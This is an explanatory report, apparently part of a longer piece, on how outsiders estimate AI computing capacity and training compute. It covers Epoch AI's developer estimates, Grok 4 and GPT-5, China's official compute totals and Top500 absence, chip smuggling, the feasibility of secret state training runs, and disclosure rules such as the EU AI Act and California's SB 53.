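Arguments about what a company would be willing to do go out of date as its computing capacity grows. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. He said that tying up about half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". By the end of that year, OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents, so 200,000 H100s would have been 11% of its capacity.

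### How much computing power developers have

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates how much computing power five developers had for research, training and serving users. Chips that a developer rents count as used even when they are idle, because the explorer does not estimate utilisation. The figures are for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
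|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | SpaceX's statements about Colossus |

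The SpaceXAI estimate comes from the explorer's documentation, while Epoch AI's launch announcement gave 615,000. No Chinese developer is included.

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of those based on power capacity. The company disclosed 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling. It allowed a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW was facility power, which would lower the result. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the figure from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first result. The two estimates for the end of 2024 agreed less well, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

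The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The memo was also meant for investors, so OpenAI had an interest in how the comparison looked.

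The main difficulty with Google and Meta is estimating how much of each company's hardware goes to its AI laboratory. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google's laboratory, DeepMind, accounts for 35% of the cloud half, mainly through companies' use of its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's laboratory accounts for roughly half of the company's total, but describes this estimate as "vibe-sy".

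OpenAI's total capacity could far overstate the compute it uses for the final training runs of its released models. If all 1.74 million H100e ran for a year at 30% utilisation, they would perform 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP. If half of the capacity goes to R&D and a tenth of R&D goes to final runs, in line with the shares given earlier, that leaves 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for all the models OpenAI releases in a year. This is a rough illustration, because the first share is from 2025 and the second is a share of 2024 spending.

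Many clusters do not serve a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the same five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, and about 16 million were operating if chips take one quarter to install. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million. If installation takes two quarters, about 12 million were operating and the five developers' share would be close to half, although the longer delay would also lower the figures for Google and Meta.

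Epoch AI does not break down the rest but suggests that it goes to smaller developers, running freely downloadable models, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, so the leading developers' share may have risen since.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

When a developer doesn't publish a model's total training compute, outsiders can estimate it with either formula from the first section, using the model's parameters and training tokens or the chips and time used to train it. Epoch AI prefers the formula based on parameters and tokens when both numbers are available, because it doesn't require an assumption about utilisation.

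If the figures for both formulas are missing, analysts can estimate training computation from the model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. For each test, they fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training computation is known, then find the computation that matches the new model's score. They take the median of the results across several tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose true totals it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true total was 1.0 × 10^24, and underestimated Llama 3 405B at 2.6 × 10^25, when the true total was 3.8 × 10^25.

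Benchmark scores become less useful for estimating training computation as training methods improve. A newer model can match an older one's score with less computation, so a curve fitted to older models gives too high an estimate. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation also raises their scores. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

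Epoch AI grades each estimate by how far off it could be, with 90% confidence. A "confident" estimate could be off by a factor of 3, a "likely" one by a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 31. Even a "confident" estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has a range of 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27, which is too wide to tell whether the run passed 10^27.

### Grok 4 and the largest known run

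xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million chip-hours on H100s. It started from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Its main evidence was the company's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

Epoch AI puts the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach that in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at 29% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is slightly below the typical range, or 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is above it. If xAI used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the same chip-hours would give only 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Other estimates differ even more. Transformer reported that some people thought xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but called the claim dubious and noted that other estimates were closer to 10^26.

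A cluster's size doesn't show what it was used for. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips from February 2025, so it could have supplied 586 million chip-hours from March to June. That is more than twice what Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 needed.

On 22 September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its research still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, which would mean that no model released in 2026 had a higher published estimate of training compute. Parts of the summary may have been out of date, because it also listed New Carlisle as the largest known data center, with about 700,000 H100 equivalents, when Colossus 2 already had far more computing capacity.

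The record may also be old because developers have published too little about newer models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the institute's database covers more than 3,700 models and was last updated on 24 November 2026. But Epoch AI noted in May that it had limited data on leading closed models released after early 2025.

Estimates of training compute already had large gaps in mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only nine had high-precision estimates. Eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate and were listed because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP but could not be confident.

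Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The projection includes only announced models whose training computation can be estimated, so secrecy could lower the count even if developers train as many as expected.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train either model.

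The likely reason is a change in post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to improve a model's reasoning with much more post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and the new methods could achieve the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

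OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were catching up. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would have more chips and post-training could not keep growing so quickly on its own.

OpenAI's power capacity more than tripled during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, and its projected R&D computing bill rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than its predecessor's, although an estimate based on the growth in capacity would have predicted a large increase.

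### Where a training run ends

What counted as the training run was fairly clear for GPT-3, because nearly all the computation went into predicting text from a fixed dataset. It is less clear with reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training. In this method, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

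Generating attempts during reinforcement learning is inference, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for learning from a token. If the model generates many attempts and learns from only a few, most of the computation can go into generation. The usual formula misses this computation if it counts only the tokens the model learned from. Chips also run less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training. An outsider therefore can't reliably estimate operations from chip-hours without knowing how the developer divided those hours between the two.

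xAI said that it had spent ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The effect on the total depends on a share that xAI did not give. Suppose that both models had the same amount of pre-training, and take Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. If reinforcement learning made up 1% of Grok 3's training, Grok 4's total would be 5.0 × 10^26. If it made up 10%, the total would be 8.7 × 10^26.

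Synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, raises a similar problem. A developer can use a large model to write examples for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the computation used to train the large model should count toward the smaller one's total. The model that writes the examples can also belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu recount that Anthropic said MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

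The choice can decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The amounts in this example are invented:

| What counts as training | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.0 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| Learning from successful attempts | 0.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Generating all the attempts | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Generating synthetic data with a larger model | 0.4 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 |
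| Training that larger model | 6.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

The total triples from the first row to the last and passes 10^27 only if the larger model's own training counts.

Researchers have had to choose their own rules for what counts as training a model. Epoch AI's database includes the training of any existing model that a developer builds on, but records later fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, in a separate column. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and post-training, and count a shared base model only once when a developer releases several versions of it. Both rules leave out failed runs and preparatory experiments. If a developer keeps training the same base model and releases an improved version every few months, the total for the latest version includes the training of all the earlier ones, even though no single run was that large.

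## What governments publish and what they withhold

Governments also pay for large clusters, and how much they disclose depends mainly on who the machine is for. A national laboratory usually publishes its computer's speed, power use and scientific work, while an intelligence agency may publish nothing. Commercial sites that a state subsidises or partly owns, which are common in China, fall between the two.

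| Kind of project | Existence | Size | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian research machine | Public | Speed and power usually public | Often public, through procurement rules | Described in scientific papers |
| State-backed commercial site | Usually public | Often an announced speed, without its precision | At most a total investment | Owners rarely name customers |
| Military or intelligence system | Sometimes public | Rarely public | At most part of a larger budget | Secret |

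### Research machines and their prices

El Capitan, the fastest American research machine, is unusually well documented. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives its speed (1.809 EFLOPS at 64 bits), its chips (AMD's MI300A) and its power draw (29.7 MW). Elektroniktidningen's *Så bluffar USA om sina superdatorer* (2025), an article in a Swedish trade magazine, puts the cost at six billion kronor, or roughly $600 million. That comes to about $20 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $26 billion that Epoch AI assumes for the computing hardware of a commercial site. The two figures need not match, because the chips differ and El Capitan's power figure is measured draw rather than capacity. El Capitan's size and price are public, but much of its work is secret because its owner is the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

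Britain's fastest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,400 Nvidia "superchips" (Pandey, 2026, *China Reclaims Global Supercomputing Crown With LineShine Debut*). The British government announced £225 million for it in 2023, or about £42,000 per superchip. Outsiders can rarely calculate this figure for a company's cluster.

Prices may be harder to find for the next generation of government-backed clusters. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced two supercomputers, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory and Discovery at Oak Ridge. Solstice is planned to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100e, three times Horinger's estimated capacity. The suppliers are to share the costs, so government spending will not equal the price of the machines. The European Union plans to invest €20 billion in "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI processors each, but that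 figure is not the price of a site.

China's best-documented large machine is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Dongarra (2026) describes its processors, memory, network and power draw (about 42 MW), and lists applications from weather forecasting to drug discovery. Dongarra notes that the processor's manufacturer is not stated, and gives no cost for the machine. According to Tom's Hardware, LineShine was reportedly built without public funding, in which case there may be no public contract.

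Even the size of LineShine is slightly uncertain. Each node, or unit of the machine, has 608 processor cores, so the 13,789,440 cores in its Top500 entry amount to 22,680 nodes. Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputers, gives 23,552 and says the benchmark run used more nodes than were used in the first scientific paper about the machine. This 4% discrepancy is far smaller than the errors in estimates for commercial sites.

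LineShine is the fastest machine on the Top500 list, but it would be a small AI cluster. Its peak of 40 EFLOPS at 8 bits equals about 20,000 H100e, a quarter of Horinger and 1.4% of Colossus 2. Its 8-bit format also handles only whole numbers. With 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than nine years. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that LineShine would not make the top five if the largest cloud companies submitted their systems. Research machines are the easiest clusters to learn about, but so far they have contributed little to the largest training runs.

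### How China left the Top500

An owner enters the Top500 by running Linpack, a test that times the computer on a very large set of equations, and submitting the result. In November 2019 China had 228 of the 500 systems and the United States had 117. By November 2025 China had 40, mostly older machines that newer ones had not yet pushed off the list. A year later China had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

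China kept building supercomputers. According to Elektroniktidningen, the United States responded to China's record-breaking machines by blacklisting their suppliers, and Chinese institutions then stopped reporting. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the Top500 list and wrote the LineShine report, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit.

Accounts differ on when this happened. Reuters gives 2023, while Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, says China had submitted no Linpack result since 2019. Both could be partly right if China stopped submitting results for its fastest machines first and for smaller ones later.

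In 2021 a team of scientists revealed that China had a computer capable of more than 1 EFLOPS, Sunway OceanLight, by entering work done on it in a prize competition and reporting its performance. OceanLight and Tianhe-3, another unlisted Chinese machine, have reached about 1.3 EFLOPS. Elektroniktidningen describes them as the first two computers in the world to pass 1 EFLOPS and calculates that they would still have ranked third and fourth in November 2025.

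Scientific papers are useful because researchers have to describe a machine to get credit for using it. One LineShine project, which screened ten trillion chemical compounds for possible drugs, reported using 20,480 nodes for 22.6 hours. Outsiders can learn from this that the machine exists, has at least that many nodes and has been used for drug screening. The papers reveal much less about costs, or about jobs run by people who do not want publicity.

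LineShine's appearance on the list in June 2026 surprised specialists. Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, said the surprise was the decision to submit the machine, not its speed. Tom's Hardware suggests that disclosure had become less risky because the machine contains no Western parts that the United States could cut off.

### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes a single figure for the country's AI computing power, which the American government does not. In April 2026 a vice minister of industry and information technology put it at 1,882 EFLOPS as of the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). A *South China Morning Post* report, republished by The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, compared this figure with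 China's presence on the Top500 and described a possible "dark pool" of computing power.

The factor of 6,000 implies that China's listed systems totaled about 0.31 EFLOPS. Part of the difference comes from precision, because the Top500 uses 64-bit arithmetic and the official total almost certainly uses 16-bit. The Star's report estimates that the total would fall to 120–230 EFLOPS at the Top500's precision, which is still about 400 to 700 times the listed figure.

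The rest comes mainly from what each figure includes. The official total covers AI data centers across the country, while the Top500 covers only machines whose owners ran the test and submitted the result. Most commercial AI clusters in both America and China are missing from the Top500. All 500 systems on the June 2026 list had a combined speed of 18.74 EFLOPS, while Colossus 2 alone has a peak speed of about 1,460 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision.

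The ratio of 6,000 meant little, because one owner's decision to submit a result cut it to about a seventh. LineShine added 2.198 EFLOPS to China's listed total in June, so the official figure for that month was less than 1,000 times the listed total.

Outsiders need to know the numerical precision behind China's official computing total to convert it into a number of chips, but officials tend to leave it out. *2025中国算力大会* (Huanqiu, 2025), a report on a vice minister's speech, gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 without stating the precision. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the same figure and labels it 16-bit. Later totals seem to continue that series. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that the ministry announced that total for June 2026, up 177% in a year. This is consistent with the earlier figure, since a 177% increase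 from 788 EFLOPS would give 2,183.

An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. Therefore:

1,882 × 10^18 / (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 1.9 million H100e

WAM's *China’s digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026) gives the most recent figure for China, 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, or about 2.6 million H100e. Colossus 2 has more than half as much at one site. If China's total were in 8-bit operations, its H100e figure would be half as large.

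Chinese agencies give different figures for the country's intelligent computing power. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June, 10% more than the ministry's figure for the same date (Internet Info Agency (2026)). He said this was a 50.9% increase since the end of 2025, which matches the National Data Administration figure of 1,590 EFLOPS reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The government therefore seems to have at least two data series, and an outsider who mixes them will miscalculate the growth rate.

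| Date | Agency | EFLOPS | H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.80 million |
| End of December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| End of March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| End of June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.42 million |
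| End of September 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

Older Chinese totals are even easier to misread because they often include ordinary computing. Chinese policy distinguishes general computing (ordinary processors), intelligent computing (AI chips) and supercomputing. CAICT's *White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from a state think tank, put the country's total at 135 EFLOPS in 2020, of which intelligent computing made up a little over 40%. The government's target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS in total, including 105 for AI. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a study by an American intelligence company and a policy institute, treats the AI target as a 32-bit figure, which would make it about 210 EFLOPS at 16 bits. If so, comparing the 105 directly with the 788 EFLOPS of June 2025 would exaggerate how far China had exceeded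 its target.

Some of the recent growth may also come from better counting. The total for September 2026 was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. The ministry's figure therefore rose by 828 EFLOPS, or about 840,000 H100e, in the six months to March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100e in all of 2026. Other Chinese chips, smuggled chips and older stock could explain the rise, but so could the ministry's counting of sites it had previously missed.

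A market forecast partly supports the total. The research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. But the 87.9% growth rate implies only about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 14% below the National Data Administration's figure. IDC had earlier forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, so its estimates have changed a lot.

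### What the total leaves out

Outsiders can't check the official total against a list of sites. In July 2026 the ministry said China had 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 GPUs each, according to AFPBB News' *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (2026), but the announcement gives no names, addresses or owners. Officials probably have much of this information. A national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, and in September the ministry said it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

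Researchers can identify some Chinese-owned AI data centers from local announcements. Strider and SCSP found 207, of which 106 were at least partly operational by early 2025. The operational sites with published speeds totaled about 350 EFLOPS, less than half the official total for June 2025, though the study could not consistently establish the numerical precision of those speeds. Sites that had only been announced accounted for another 395 EFLOPS. The study's headline figure of 750 EFLOPS combines the two groups, so it includes planned capacity that may take years to build.

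Information on cost is even vaguer. Strider and SCSP put total investment in the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, a joint project of Huawei and two state-owned companies, at about $1.5 billion, but do not break it down into buildings, chips and other spending. Tao reports electricity subsidies of up to 50% in provinces such as Gansu and Inner Mongolia for large sites that use domestic chips. In the earlier worked example, a subsidy of that size reduced the cost of a training run by only 3–4%. The conditions attached to state support may be more useful to outsiders than the amounts. New guidelines require data centers that receive government support to use only domestic chips, so a subsidy is some indication of which chips a site uses.

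Official statistics on use are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports an overall utilisation rate of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities but does not define the rate. It may be the share of equipment that is switched on or rented out. It cannot be the utilisation of a training run, which rarely exceeds 50%. A national average could also hide low use in some regions. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that data centers in the programme to move computing to western China stand idle and struggle to sell their capacity.

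### Checking the total against a count of chips

ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power without relying on the official total, by adding up the chips that China has bought, smuggled and made. The medians are:

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
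| **Chips in China** | **about 1.8 million** | |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **All chips available to China** | **about 2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Estimates of legal imports are the best supported, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings indicate roughly how much they sell in China. About 1.5 million H20s provide nearly half of the legally imported computing power. Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-made total.

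The count of 1.8 million H100e inside China falls between the official figures for December 2025 (1.6 million) and March 2026 (1.9 million), roughly the period it covers. This is good evidence that the official total is the right order of magnitude and is measured in 16-bit operations. It also makes a very large hidden reserve unlikely, since the chips would have to be made in China or imported.

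But the match is close partly by luck, since the three ranges add up to anywhere from 1.1 to 3.0 million H100e. The two figures also may not cover the same chips. ChinaTalk counts chips that China has acquired, including any that have since failed, while the official total covers capacity at data centers. If operators don't report smuggled chips to the ministry, the official figure for March should instead be compared with 1.36 million H100e, which it exceeds by 40%.

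The official total and the 2.8 million are not directly comparable, though they looked close by September 2026. The official figure includes nine more months of growth, and the 2.8 million includes about a million H100e in other countries. ChinaTalk calls remote access the most uncertain part of its estimate. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves customers based in China, and none would say.

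In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The two analysts compared their estimates only after finishing. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the count of AI chips in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It makes two estimates, one from chips that disappear on their way to legitimate buyers and one from the market for banned chips inside China.

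Epoch AI compiled cases of suspected chip diversion to China from indictments and news investigations, which add up to the equivalent of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, although they explicitly claim in the indictment that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may or may not be in China.

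Epoch AI then discounted the allegations, since some may be false, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators have found about a quarter of the total, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This assumption drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips and others with deals for thousands. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up the result to include the rest, which gave a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because indictments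 contain specific quantities.

Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips. The estimates are closer in number of chips, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. Both draw on a Center for a New American Security study of 2024 smuggling, so they are not independent. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. The Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

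Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would raise the estimated number of H100 equivalents in China from 1.8 million to 2.0 million. At the top of Epoch AI's range, the total would be nearly 3 million, and smuggled chips would provide more than half of China's AI computing power.

### Military and intelligence computing

In the United States, companies that supply classified computing make some facts about it public. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, with construction starting in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 GW across Amazon's government cloud regions, including those cleared for Secret and Top Secret work. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.3 GW would cost $49 billion, so the announced cost and size are at least consistent.

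If the 1.3 GW of capacity had as many H100e per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would total about 1.5 million H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. But the announcement did not say how the capacity would be divided between classified and unclassified work, or which agencies would use it and for what purposes.

Government budgets reveal less. The United States publishes the total budget of its intelligence agencies each year, but not the amount for each agency or project. In 2024 the total, including military intelligence, was more than $100 billion. The cost of a very large cluster could go unnoticed in a total of that size.

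For China, the most detailed public study of military ties is by Strider and SCSP. They identified 318 organisations that own, operate or supply AI data centers, then screened these and their parent companies, 856 organisations in all. Of these, 88 (about 10%) had a tie to the military, the defence industry or an entity under American restrictions. Fifty-nine had ties to the military, 53 to the defence industry and 29 to restricted entities, and some had more than one kind of tie.

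A company can count as having a tie just by being registered as a supplier to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). By a similar test, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle would have military ties, because they sell cloud services to the Pentagon. The finding shows that the Chinese military has commercial links to the companies that run these data centers, but not that it uses any particular cluster. Strider sells this kind of analysis, and SCSP exists to strengthen America's position in the competition with China, so both have reasons to emphasise the links.

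The Chengdu center advertises "smart military" services, including drone development and the analysis of images for combat. This is evidence that the center wants military customers, but it does not show whether the center has any or how many of its chips they use.

### Could a state train a large model in secret?

There is no well-documented public case of a state secretly training a model on the scale of the leading companies' largest runs. By itself, this is weak evidence that no state has done so, because a successful secret project would not be publicly documented.

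States have a motive to hide large clusters, since both American and Chinese planners expect AI to matter in war. Strider and SCSP quote an article in the PLA's newspaper that describes future armies as willing to "trade computing power for time". A large state can afford the roughly $7.9 billion that a cluster of 100,000 B200 chips costs in the earlier worked example, and taking over existing chips for a few months would cost far less. China kept computers as large as OceanLight out of the official rankings for years.

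The main argument against a secret project is that its physical needs are hard to hide. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, with 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, takes about 217,000 H100 equivalents. In China, that would be a quarter of Huawei's expected 2026 output. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits that output, so a large military order would leave other customers visibly short of chips. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the chips would need about 455 MW of IT power, twice as much as the largest Chinese site on Epoch AI's list. A new site of that size would need cooling equipment and a substation that satellites could photograph.

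The staff of a large AI project would be hard to hide. GPT-4 and Gemini each had hundreds of contributors, and colleagues would notice if that many specialists stopped publishing or left their companies at once. Weapons laboratories do keep thousands of people quiet, but they built up their staff over decades.

These arguments work best against a new project at a new site. A government could instead take over part of the existing computing capacity. For China, 217,000 H100e is only about 8% of the official total for September. The government could spread the work over several data centers, at some loss of efficiency. The buildings would look the same from above, and the missing capacity might pass for an ordinary shortage. The developers' own staff could do the work.

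Smaller runs are even easier to hide. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes the equivalent of about 22,000 H100s and, at Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, 46 MW. Horinger could do it in 24 days. Neither satellite images nor chip supply data could rule out a secret run of that size in China.

The argument from chip supply is weaker for the United States, where Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100e in 2026. If Amazon completes its government regions as announced, and one agency could use all of them, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about two weeks. The better reason to doubt such a run is that a government may not need one. It can buy access to a company's model or adapt one that a developer has published, as DeepSeek did with V3, for a small fraction of the computation. Such a project, if secret, would need so few chips that none of the methods for measuring clusters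 would detect it.

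## What disclosure laws and inspections could reveal

A government can make a company disclose things that satellite images can't show, such as how much computation went into a model or who rents a cluster. The European Union, the US Commerce Department and several American states have made such rules. Under most of them, companies report to a regulator, and the public sees little of the information. No treaty lets one country check another's AI clusters, though researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

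| Rule | Threshold | Information required | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for notification | Training computation, training time, energy use | European Commission | A list of models above the threshold |
| EU data center energy reporting | 500 kW of IT power | Location, owner, power capacity, energy use | A European database | National and EU totals |
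| US order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP for models, 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Training plans and test results; each cluster's location and total speed | Commerce Department | Nothing required |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents | The public; incidents go to a state office | Framework and model reports, without training computation |
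| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Registration, safety framework, serious incidents | A state office | Safety framework |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | About 760 H100s | Who owns the customers of foreign data centers | Chip exporters and the Commerce Department | Nothing required |

### Rules about models

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the figure that outsiders want, the amount of computation used to train a model. Companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must include this figure in their technical documentation and give the documentation to the European Commission on request. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and adds testing and security requirements.

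The Commission has to publish a list of such models, but not how much computation was used to train them. A listed model has probably passed 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can also list models for other reasons.

The Act's preamble also helps to define where a training run ends, by counting pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards total training compute. Under that rule, the total for the model in the earlier invented example would be at least 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP, 50% more than for pre-training alone. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would reveal nothing about a state's secret project.

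California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties under it. A developer has to work out whether a model has passed the threshold, but does not have to publish the total number of operations. A report published to comply with SB 53 suggests that the model has passed the threshold, but only weakly, because a company may publish the same kind of report for smaller models.

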